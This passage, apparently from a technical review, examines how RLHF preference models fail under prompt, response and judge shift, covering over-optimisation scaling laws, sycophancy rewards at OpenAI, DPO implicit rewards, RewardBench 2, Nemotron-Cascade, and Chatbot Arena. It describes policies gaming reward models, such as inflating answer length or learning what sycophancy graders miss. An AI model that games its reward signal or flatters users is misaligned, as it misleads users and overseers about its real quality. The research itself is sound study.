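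OpenAI's second account focused on release decisions. The company said it would treat behavior problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process and, in some cases, to let users who volunteer to give feedback try a model early. Relying on volunteers brings back the selection problem, but they can explain what bothers them, which users can't do with a thumbs-down rating alone.

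Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts during training only when an answer is also helpful enough, much like the threshold in *GDPO*. A goodbye in the middle of a conversation would then receive no reward. OpenAI instead targeted sycophancy directly, an approach closer to its rule-based rewards. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored GPT-5's answers for sycophancy on conversations resembling real traffic and used the score as a reward in training.

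On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main fast model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The A/B result is more convincing because it comes from a random sample of answers to real users, whether or not anyone had rated them. OpenAI called that result preliminary, and both results depend on how its graders define sycophancy. If the same kind of grader supplied the training reward, some of the improvement may come from the model learning what the grader misses.

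OpenAI kept learning from users in other ways. GPT-5 came with a router that decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should answer. OpenAI continued to train the router on signals from real use, including when people switched models and which answers they preferred, and on measurements of whether the answers were correct.

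## Testing preference models on unfamiliar prompts and answers

OpenAI changed several things at once in its GPT-4o update, so the company couldn't say how much each change contributed to the failure. Controlled experiments avoid that problem by changing only the prompts or only the answers. Most replace real users with something easier to control, such as translated text or a larger model's judgments.

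### How far training can go before quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimisation using a 6-billion-parameter preference model from the InstructGPT project in place of human judges. This "gold model" labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used the labels to train smaller preference models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a smaller model and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's answers.

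They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the preference model picks the one it scores highest. Either way, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

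Here $a$ sets the early gain and $b$ sets how fast it wears off. The gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning. If the formulas hold that far, the gain falls back to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-$n$ and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$.

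Larger preference models led to better gold scores. In reinforcement learning, $a$ was the same for every size, so a larger model made the early gains last longer but didn't speed them up. More data also helped, though preference models of every size stayed close to chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as much data helped substantially, while making four passes over the same data added nothing. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the study found no explicit law for the amount of data, which would be useful to a developer with a labelling budget.

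For a given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The fall in the gold score is more than the winner's curse can explain. Suppose a score equals an answer's true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow bell curves. Each extra point of score then brings an expected gain in quality of

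$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

If the errors have a quarter of the variance of quality, the gain is 0.8 points. Simple noise can shrink the gain but never make it negative, so it would make training disappointing but not harmful. Response shift could explain the fall, but so could errors that are usually small and occasionally enormous, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

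Gao and colleagues used the same gold model to label the training data and judge the results, on the same kinds of prompts. Their curves therefore exclude the effects of prompt shift and judge shift, which a real product would also have.

### Accuracy when the prompts or the answers change

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested an open preference model from the OpenAssistant project on the summarisation comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. To create a shift, they translated the articles (the prompts), the summaries (the answers) or both from English into French, Spanish and German.

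The tests measured calibration as well as accuracy. When a calibrated model is 80% confident, it is right 80% of the time. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

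Accuracy fell by 6.6 points on unfamiliar answers but by only 2.0 points on unfamiliar prompts. One likely reason is that both answers in a comparison share a prompt, so an error the prompt causes in both scores partly cancels out.

The preference model may also have looked robust to prompt shift because it paid little attention to the prompt. In a second test, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. Even when the prompts were completely random, accuracy fell less than they expected. Someone who reads two summaries without the article can often guess which is better from the writing, but can't tell which is faithful to the article. A preference model that ignores prompts can also judge answers by their writing, so it will look robust when the prompts change.

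Every prompt in this test also asked for a summary. In Anthropic's experiments, where changing the prompt could reverse which answer was right, preference models did much worse than chance on unfamiliar conversations. The 2.0 points are therefore a poor guide to how preference models will perform when users start asking for different things.

In the scrambling test, light scrambling of the answers lowered the preference model's accuracy faster than its confidence, making it overconfident. Heavy scrambling lowered both, so calibration recovered. Because a policy drifts gradually during reinforcement learning, many of its answers probably resemble the light-scrambling case, where the preference model is wrong more often but almost as confident.

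The researchers tried to detect unfamiliar pairs using only the preference model's two scores. Their method rated a pair with translated answers as more unusual than an ordinary pair about 73% of the time, and a pair with a translated prompt only 63% of the time. Anthropic's detector did better on a different task, but it needed the model's internal activations.

### Preference models hidden inside language models

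Many developers now skip the separate preference model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. It relies on the formula for the best policy under the RLHF objective, which one can turn around to recover the score from the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + c(x).$$

The term $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when comparing those answers. A language model trained with DPO is therefore also an implicit preference model, which favours the answer whose probability has increased more relative to the reference model.

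Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit reward models on UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena data, and tested each on five other datasets. On familiar data the two were about equally good, with the explicit model ahead in 52.4% of experiments. On unfamiliar data the explicit model was ahead in 95.2% of experiments, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

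These datasets differ in prompts, answers and judges, so the researchers also ran two narrower tests. To test prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, with the same labellers. To test response shift, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts and its judge, GPT-4, but had newer models write the answers. The explicit model did better in both tests.

The difference also appeared in training. Lin and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with two further rounds of DPO on new prompts, labeling its answers with either an explicit or an implicit preference model. Its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

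Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, later narrowed this conclusion. They found that implicit models rely more on the exact words of an answer than explicit ones do, so raising the score of one answer may leave the score of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it. Implicit models therefore did worse when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers, but as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. The better choice depends on whether users will mostly see familiar content in new wording or new content.

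DPO doesn't prevent over-optimisation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score.

### Tests built from users' prompts

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests preference models on 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased messages from WildChat users. For most prompts, the model has to pick the one good answer out of four. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, the most widely used test of this kind.

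That drop doesn't measure prompt shift. Random guessing scores 25% on the new test and 50% on the old one, and the new tasks are harder. The researchers also selected the prompts for quality and added artificial constraints to some of them. The answer marked right is the one that is correct or follows the instructions, even if the user would have preferred another.

Their reinforcement learning experiments say more about shift. They trained Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter supervised model against 17 preference models, always with prompts from Tülu's own preference data. The policy started at 54.1, averaged over nine benchmarks. Leaving out three preference models that they had deliberately trained on reversed labels, the results were:

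| Preference model built on | Its comparisons | RewardBench 2 score | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | Tülu's, in some cases with Skywork's added | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tülu | Only Skywork's | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tülu's, in some cases with Skywork's added | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

Preference models trained only on Skywork's separate set of 80,000 comparisons scored well on the test, but the policy gained 3 to 4 points instead of 5 to 7. Malik and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the unfamiliar prompts. However, Tülu's data also included answers from the model being trained, so response shift could explain part of the shortfall. Only two runs used Skywork's data alone. Adding Tülu's comparisons to Skywork's removed the shortfall.

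The preference models in the last row had the highest test scores but the worst results in policy training. They were trained on the right prompts but started from a different model than the policy did. The two starting models, Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tülu 3, share a base model but went through different later training. These preference models were still the best at choosing among 16 finished answers. Across 113 preference models, the test score correlated strongly (0.87) with success at this simpler task, so developers can rely on the test much more for filtering answers than for training a policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already reported that, among the top models, a higher score on the original RewardBench went with worse results after RLHF.

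Liu and colleagues conclude in their survey that many preference models for step-by-step reasoning also become unreliable when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes, especially models that output only a score.

### Nemotron-Cascade: training only on familiar prompts

Nvidia encountered prompt shift while building chat and reasoning models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two open models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, that the company trained in stages, first with RLHF and then with reinforcement learning on following precise instructions, mathematics, competitive programming and software repair, in that order.

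Wang and colleagues observed that training often became unstable or collapsed when the RLHF stage included prompts unlike those in the preference data. They blame inaccurate or misleading scores from the preference model. They publish no comparison of runs with and without such prompts, so it isn't clear how unfamiliar a prompt had to be to cause these failures.

Their training algorithm, GRPO, may have made the problem worse, because dividing by the standard deviation of the scores magnifies noise when the scores differ little. If the preference model's scores for a prompt are only noise, the policy may still take a full-sized step in a random direction.

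Nvidia's solution was to draw the RLHF prompts from the preference dataset. It also removed prompts about mathematics and competitive programming, because automatic checkers in the later stages could judge those answers more reliably. In an early experiment with the mathematics prompts included, the model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, dropped by 2%.

The preference dataset had 82,000 comparisons. About 46,000 came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and Nvidia generated others by having a language model rewrite a prompt to be slightly off-topic and a strong model answer the rewritten version. That answer became the bad one in the pair, and a weaker model's answer to the original prompt became the good one. To rank such a pair correctly, a preference model has to check the answers against the prompt, because the quality of the writing doesn't show which one is good. LeVine and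 colleagues' model apparently did too little of this checking.

The size of the preference model also mattered in Nvidia's experiments with an earlier 7-billion-parameter policy, which compared preference models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest model's scores depended more on style, and the policy raised its score by writing longer answers. With the largest, answer length stayed much more stable and accuracy on AIME 2025 was about 3% higher.

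Training with the small preference model required extra measures to prevent collapse. With a weak KL penalty, training stayed stable for 350 steps. Averaging the loss over whole answers instead of individual tokens extended that to 550 steps, and squeezing the scores into a range from −1 to 1, so that no single outlier could dominate, extended it to 950. The last change raised the policy's score on ArenaHard, a set of difficult chat questions, from 48.7 to 50.8, but the style-corrected score fell from 46.6 to 45.8, so the additional training seems to have improved mainly the presentation. With the 72-billion-parameter preference model, Nvidia got equally good results without the KL penalty or the other two measures.

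Using only familiar prompts makes training stable, but the preference model never scores the policy's answers to other kinds of requests. For those, the policy relies on whatever carries over from its training on familiar prompts. Suppose familiar kinds of prompts make up 70% of traffic, and training improves answers to them by 10 points and to the rest by 2. The average improvement for users is 7.6 points, but a test drawn from the preference dataset would show 10.

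RLHF improved Nemotron-Cascade's results in mathematics and programming even though it included no such prompts, largely because the model's answers became less repetitive and wordy. But it lowered the model's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as length limits, because the answers people like best don't always follow them. Nvidia corrected this in the next stage by using a program to check whether answers followed the instructions.

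No program can check advice about a family quarrel, though. If the preference data lacks requests of that kind, a developer who follows Nvidia's recipe uses neither method to train on them. HelpSteer3 reduces this problem because most of its prompts come from chatbot users, but it can't contain requests that people started making after its prompts were collected. The developer would have to collect comparisons of answers to these new requests before adding the requests to the training prompts.

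### What the theory explains, and what it assumes

Tang and colleagues bound the difference between the value a developer measures for a policy and its true value in use. The developer takes $n$ prompts from user traffic, has the policy write $K$ answers to each, and averages the preference model's scores, minus any KL penalty. The error is at most the sum of three parts:

$$|\text{measured}-\text{true}| \;\le\; \text{sampling error}+\text{reward-shift error}+\text{KL-clipping error}.$$

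Sampling error comes from testing on a limited number of prompts and answers. For a policy fixed in advance, with scores between 0 and 1 and no KL penalty, it is with probability $1-\delta$ at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2nK}}.$$

With 10,000 prompts, eight answers per prompt and 95% confidence, that comes to 0.02. Extra answers reduce only the second term, so adding new prompts helps more than adding new answers to old ones.

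Reward-shift error comes from using the preference model on data it wasn't trained on. It is at most

$$C_{\text{prompt}}\times C_{\text{policy}}\times\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the preference model's typical error (the root mean square) on its own training distribution. $C_{\text{prompt}}$ is the measure of mismatch that came to 1.94 in the worked example at the start. $C_{\text{policy}}$ does the same job for answers, taking the prompt with the worst mismatch.

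For best-of-$n$ sampling with no tied answers, $C_{\text{policy}}$ is exactly $n/\sqrt{2n-1}$, which is about 2.9 for $n=16$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the mix of prompts from the worked example, the limit on the reward-shift error is about 0.56, or 28 times the sampling error of 0.02. Doubling the number of test prompts would reduce the sampling error to 0.014 but would not change the limit on the reward-shift error.

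The limit is a worst case, and it soon stops being informative. For $n = 1{,}000$, $C_{\text{policy}}$ is 22, so even with perfectly matched prompts the limit is 2.2 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The theory shows what can go wrong, and Gao and colleagues' fitted curves give a rough estimate of when it does.

The third part comes from capping how much each sampled answer contributes to the estimated KL penalty. Developers commonly do this because a few very improbable answers can dominate the estimate. A tighter cap reduces noise but introduces a bias that more data won't remove. Nemotron-Cascade avoids this error by having no KL penalty, but then nothing in its objective keeps $C_{\text{policy}}$ low.

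Drawing training prompts from the preference dataset, as Nvidia did, makes $C_{\text{prompt}}$ about 1 during training. This doesn't lower $C_{\text{prompt}}$ for real users, since that value depends on what they ask. The theory also assumes a single true reward and measures $\varepsilon$ against it. If that reward is what users want, $\varepsilon$ includes judge shift, which a test against labellers' choices can't detect.

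In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (ICLR 2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues study how well RLHF serves users who want different things. They define distortion as the best achievable average benefit to users divided by the average benefit that RLHF delivers, so a distortion of 1 is perfect. Earlier work had shown that distortion can grow exponentially with $t$, which measures how sharply people's choices follow differences in benefit.

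Oko and colleagues trace the exponential growth to a mismatch between the distribution of answers in the preference data and that of the reference model in the KL penalty. Let $B$ be an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probabilities under the two distributions. In a representative case with capped rewards, distortion grows roughly in proportion to $tB$. If answers are at most 100 times as likely under one distribution as under the other, $B$ is 4.6, and raising that ratio to 10,000 doubles $B$ to 9.2. When the distributions match, distortion grows only in proportion to $t$, which is the best possible result up to a constant factor. The analysis assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

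This gives developers a reason to collect comparisons between the reference model's own answers, as OpenAI largely did for InstructGPT. However, in one of Ackermann and colleagues' results, most of the improvement came from changing only the reference model, which created a mismatch. Both findings can be right, because the first is a bound on the worst case and the second comes from one summarisation experiment.

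A matched reference model can still keep the policy from favouring the answer a user prefers. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reference model that answers a political question with a left-leaning reply 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the neutral reply at 2 and the left-leaning one at 1. With $\beta = 1$ and a preference model that assigns exactly these values, the trained policy still gives the left-leaning reply 77% of the time. Changing the scores to 3 for the neutral reply and 0 for the left-leaning one reduces that to 31%, but larger scores also make over-optimisation more likely.

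### Repairs that reuse existing comparisons

New human comparisons, like those Anthropic collected every week for its first assistant, are the most direct remedy for unfamiliar answers. Four cheaper repairs start from comparisons that the developer already has:

| Repair | What it needs besides the old comparisons | Shift it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-invariant training (DIAL) | Unlabelled prompts and answers of the new kind | Mainly prompt shift |
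| Meta-learning (MetaRM) | Answers from the current policy | Mainly response shift |
| Reweighting (OCRM) | The probabilities that the old and new policies give each answer | Response shift |
| A larger preference model | More computing power | Both, in part |

DIAL, a method from Wu and Choudhury's *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), suits a company with many user conversations and few preference labels. One part of the network learns to tell labelled and unlabelled text apart, while training adjusts the model's internal representation to make that harder. Another part learns preferences from the labelled text. If the model represents both kinds of text similarly, the preferences should transfer to the unlabelled text. DIAL measures the difference between the two with the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into the other. This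 distance is defined even when the distributions don't overlap, whereas importance weighting fails for types of prompts that never occur in the preference data.

Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL with a 2-billion-parameter model. DIAL raised accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% in the shift from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, and from 67.1% to 70.3% in the shift from tidied-up Reddit posts to the originals, which had slang and spelling mistakes. In the Reddit test, it closed more than half of the gap to a model trained on labelled originals. With ten labelled safety examples and 130,000 unlabelled ones, it raised accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%. DIAL did less well in the shift from short pieces of argument to whole essays, where its rank correlation with human grades was 0.56, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on graded essays.

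The method could backfire when different prompts call for opposite judgments. A preference model trained on Anthropic's data has to distinguish ordinary requests from attacks, and making the two look alike would remove the information it needs to do so.

*Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents MetaRM, which alternates between preserving the preferences in the original pairs and spreading out the scores of newer answers that the preference model had begun to rate alike. Dou and colleagues report that this improves alignment over repeated rounds of training. However, wider gaps between scores help only if the better answer gets the higher score, and the old comparisons are a weak guide to which answer is better when the new answers are very different from the old ones.

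OCRM, the reweighting method of Ackermann and colleagues, can't correct prompt shift because the prompt's probability cancels out of its weights. It also requires the probabilities from the model that wrote the original answers, which developers who download a public dataset often can't obtain. In the main summarisation tests, OCRM raised win rates over ordinary RLHF by 9 to 28 points, depending on the model. On a chatbot dataset, the gains were only 3 to 4 points. A larger preference model judged the answers in both cases.

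None of the DIAL or OCRM tests used chatbot traffic. The Reddit posts come closest, since real people wrote them, but they wrote them for other people to answer. The best evidence from chatbot users' own questions supports using larger preference models. ArenaHard takes its questions from visitors to Chatbot Arena, and Nvidia's policy scored highest there when trained against the 72-billion-parameter preference model, even after the correction for style. A GPT-4 model, rather than the visitors, judged the answers.

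## Why RLHF studies report different results: data, method or test

In March and April 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic reported opposite results on whether RLHF makes a language model worse at academic tests. InstructGPT's scores fell on several of them, a loss known as an alignment tax, and OpenAI had to change its training method to recover most of it. Anthropic's two largest models improved, which Anthropic called an alignment bonus.

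### A tax at OpenAI and a bonus at Anthropic

Ouyang and colleagues tested the 175-billion-parameter model at several stages. These are its scores out of 100 when the prompt included a few worked examples:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised model | After reinforcement learning | With pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
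| DROP (the same, with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (most plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (whether one statement follows from another) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning cost 18 points on SQuADv2 and 13 on translation, though RTE rose by ten. The last column shows OpenAI's repair. During reinforcement learning, the model also trained on text from GPT-3's original training data, which added a term to the objective:

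$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\log \pi(x).$$

OpenAI trained on eight pieces of this text for every answer the policy wrote, which doubled the training time. The released InstructGPT was trained this way.

A stronger KL penalty, which would have been a simpler fix, didn't restore the 1.3-billion-parameter model's scores on SQuADv2 and DROP, even at a hundred times the usual strength. It also made the answers score much worse with the preference model. One likely reason is that the penalty compares the policy with its starting model only on customers' prompts. The policy can stay close to that model on those prompts and still get worse at working out, from a paragraph of census figures, which age group was the second largest. If so, the alignment tax is partly an effect of prompt shift, in which the prompts that differ from the training data are benchmark questions rather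 than users' requests.

Bai and colleagues trained seven models with RLHF, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and averaged their scores over seven benchmarks. The small models got worse. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved when the prompt contained only the question, and did about as well as before when it also contained worked examples. So RLHF may mainly have helped the large models identify the task, which worked examples also do. The coding results are consistent with this, since the code model did slightly better with a suitable prompt and without RLHF than it did with RLHF.

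The two projects differed in almost everything that could matter:

| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning prompts | API customers' | Crowdworkers', plus a larger number written by a model |
| Answers in the preference data | Mostly from supervised models | Almost all from 52B models |
| Policy sizes | 1.3B, 6B and 175B | Seven sizes up to 52B |
| Preference model | 6B for every policy | Up to 52B |
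| Supervised stage | Labellers' example answers | None, only training to imitate a prompted model |
| Weight of the KL penalty | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Red-teaming data | None | About 27% of all comparisons |
| Benchmarks | Many needed a written answer | Mostly multiple choice |

Comparing two projects can't show which of their eight differences caused the different results, but some explanations fit better than others. Policy size alone doesn't explain them. Without worked examples, reinforcement learning lowered InstructGPT's HellaSwag score by 4.2 points at the smallest size, 2.7 at the middle one and 3.8 at the largest, whereas Anthropic's models gained or lost depending on their size. The KL penalty doesn't explain the results either, since the project with the weaker penalty had the better results.

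The choice of benchmarks probably explains part of the contrast. InstructGPT's worst losses came on tasks that require a short answer or a translation, where a model trained to write full, friendly replies can lose points for its style. Anthropic's large models improved on every benchmark in its study except TriviaQA, which also requires the model to write its own answer. Anthropic's prompts for several of the other tests listed the answer options, and Bai and colleagues point out that this format tends to help large models and hurt small ones.

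But the benchmarks can't be the whole explanation, because both projects used HellaSwag. OpenAI's largest model fell from 78.1 to 74.3 on it without worked examples, while Anthropic's large models improved. (The prompts were worded differently even there.)

InstructGPT's supervised stage may also have lowered its benchmark scores. On DROP without worked examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the supervised model 15.8 and the model after reinforcement learning 13.1, so most of the loss could have come before reinforcement learning began. This is uncertain because reinforcement learning started from a different supervised model, which was trained for two passes over the labellers' answers instead of sixteen, with some pretraining text mixed in.

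Bai and colleagues at Anthropic raised another possibility in a footnote. Their comparisons came from 52-billion-parameter models, so the data matched the answers of large policies better than those of small ones. The small models may have scored lower because of this mismatch, which this report calls response shift. Bai and colleagues also found that training was less stable for small models, and attributed this to the same mismatch. But crowdworkers judged that even models more than fifty times smaller improved with training, so the preference model's scores were still informative about their answers. Testing the idea would require collecting comparisons of a small model's own answers and training it on those.

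### Changing one thing at a time

A better way to find the cause is to change one part of the process at a time. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* with Tülu 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model. They compared 14 preference datasets, two training algorithms, several preference models and several sets of prompts, and tested each resulting model on the same 11 benchmarks. The algorithms were DPO, which learns directly from the preference data, and PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train InstructGPT. Before preference training, Tülu 2 averaged 56.8 points across the benchmarks.

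| What changed | Difference in the average score |
|---|---|
| Preference dataset, from the worst of 14 to the best | 9.5 |
| The same, leaving out two datasets from Chatbot Arena | 4.8 |
| PPO instead of DPO, over five datasets | +0.7 |
| A 70B preference model instead of a 13B one | +0.6 |
| More maths and coding prompts in reinforcement learning | −0.3 to −0.7 |

Data has by far the largest effect in the table, but the comparison is uneven and makes its lead look too big. The first row gives the gap between the best and worst of 14 datasets, while the third gives the gap between only two algorithms. If the researchers had tried 14 algorithms, the gap between the best and worst would have been wider too. A fairer figure for data is the average gap between two datasets picked at random from the 14. That gap is 2.5 points, which is still more than three times the effect of changing the algorithm.

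The two Arena datasets scored worst because of the safety benchmarks. With the newer dataset, the model's safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1. Without the safety benchmarks, its average would have been 50.2, slightly above the 49.8 it started with. The older dataset lowered the full average by 2.1 points but would have raised it by 2.3 without those benchmarks. Two teams looking at the same training run could therefore honestly have disagreed about whether Arena votes improve a model, if one tested only helpfulness and the other included safety.

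The algorithm's small average effect also hides larger effects in individual areas that cancel out. PPO was 2.9 points better than DPO on coding and 2.3 better on safety, but 2.5 worse on truthfulness. Other scores hardly change whatever a developer does. All 14 datasets left the model's factual knowledge score within about a point of where it began, so a study that relies on such tests will find only small effects.

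"Data" covers prompts, answers and judgments, and the 14 datasets differ in all three. Two results from UltraFeedback isolate the effect of the judgments. The dataset contains GPT-4's overall score for each answer and its separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. Training on the overall scores gave an average of 60.3, and training on the mean of the separate scores gave 61.0. Changing how GPT-4 scored the answers therefore made as much difference as switching the algorithm.

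Ivison and colleagues also found that the effect of prompt shift depended on the preference model. When they used a 70-billion-parameter preference model and prompts from the training set of GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, the policy's GSM8K score rose from 46% to 62%. With the 13-billion-parameter preference model trained on UltraFeedback, any prompts from outside UltraFeedback gave worse results than UltraFeedback's own, even on the maths test that the new prompts were meant to help with. Nvidia's later decision to use only familiar prompts for Nemotron-Cascade is consistent with the result for the smaller model.

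The starting model can also change the result. When the researchers repeated part of the study with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, PPO again beat DPO, by 0.8 points. But adding the maths and coding prompts lowered the average from 65.8 to 58.9, compared with a drop from 62.8 to 62.4 for Tülu 2. The reasoning score fell by 20 points, which accounts for about half of Llama 3's drop. A drop that large may come from one faulty training run rather than from the prompts, but it is hard to tell without repeated runs.

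These models are now long out of date, and the RewardBench 2 experiments of 2025 change the ranking somewhat. In those experiments, building the preference model on a different starting model from the policy's did more harm than training it on comparisons from an unrelated source. Ivison and colleagues built the policy and all their preference models on Tülu 2, so the 0.6 points they reported for a larger preference model do not measure the effect of using different starting models.

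### Whether fresh answers count as data or method

DPO usually trains on a fixed set of answers that other models wrote, while PPO trains on new answers that the policy writes during training. Changing the algorithm therefore also changes the data the model learns from, which makes it hard to separate the effects of data and method when comparing the two.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, isolated this difference by comparing two methods with the same loss formula. The offline method trained on a fixed set of comparisons. In the online method, the current policy wrote each pair of answers and a preference model trained on that fixed set picked the winner, so this method used no additional human judgments. A separate 11-billion-parameter preference model stood in for people, both to label the original comparisons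 and to judge the results.

The online method reached a higher peak performance than the offline method on all four datasets, including Anthropic's helpfulness data and votes from Chatbot Arena. It also generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The gap was widest for summaries and for Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers tried many training settings for the offline method and only one for the online method, so if anything the comparison favoured the offline method.

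To test whether the online method does better because it sees more varied answers, the researchers saved every pair from an online run and trained a new model on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly. Training on the same pairs in random order removed most of the online advantage on three of the four datasets, but came close to the online result on the fourth, the Arena data. A little shuffling did no harm, so the answers need to come from roughly, but not exactly, the current policy.

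The quality of the answers didn't explain the gap between online and offline training either. The researchers had the finished online policy write new pairs of answers, which were much better than the originals, but the starting model improved only slightly when trained on them offline. Data close to what the starting model itself would write did help, and it resembles the data from the first stage of online training.

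The same comparisons can be good training for one model and nearly useless for another, depending on how closely the answers resemble the model's own. This complicates the advice to look for high-quality preference data. Two laboratories that train different models on the same dataset may well disagree about whether it works.

Online training also has a limit. In the experiment by Tang, Guo and colleagues, the preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the original answers, as in most of the cases above. The policies had only 770 million parameters. The researchers tested them on their training prompts, so the study measures response shift but not prompt shift. In the 2025 experiment with 60,000 instructions, fresh answers without new human judgments helped only a little.

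### Chatbot Arena as a test

Two teams that train identical models can still report different results if they have different people judge them. Chatbot Arena has been the most influential test with human judges. Visitors type a prompt and vote between two anonymous models' answers, and the site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula.

Chatbot Arena's users are an unusual group, so their votes may not reflect what other users prefer, even though they judge answers to their own prompts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes a user base that leans towards software developers and likes puzzles such as counting the r's in "strawberry". One released set of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. A limit of 12,000 characters per prompt also excludes long documents.

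The mix of prompts keeps changing too. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and Russian went from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. The changing mix affects scores because the Arena has stopped showing most older models to voters. If a model that is good at English and poor at Russian is removed early, its score reflects an easier test than later models are given. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through changed the final ranking of the others.

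Prompts on the Arena often repeat. In almost 200,000 single-turn conversations that reached the AI company Cohere through the site, about a fifth of the prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates of others from the same month. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. A company with many models on the site therefore gets a good idea of the prompts its models will be tested on the next month.

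Singh and colleagues measured how much such a preview helps. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, with a different share of Arena data each time, and used GPT-4o to judge each version's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the Arena.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU (factual knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
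| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, with most of the gain from the first 30%. The total amount of training stayed the same, so more data can't explain the gain. This is a large effect for a change in data alone, but the experiment used supervised fine-tuning, so it isn't direct evidence about preference models.

The researchers conclude from a slight fall in the model's MMLU score that it had overfitted to the Arena, but this is weak evidence. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, and the Tülu experiments showed that preference training barely changes such scores. A model could become much better at helping people and still get the same MMLU score. Swapping one pool of examples for another also changes the answers the model imitates, not only the prompts. To show overfitting, the researchers would need to find that the gain shrank or vanished on a second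 set of real requests from ordinary chatbot users.

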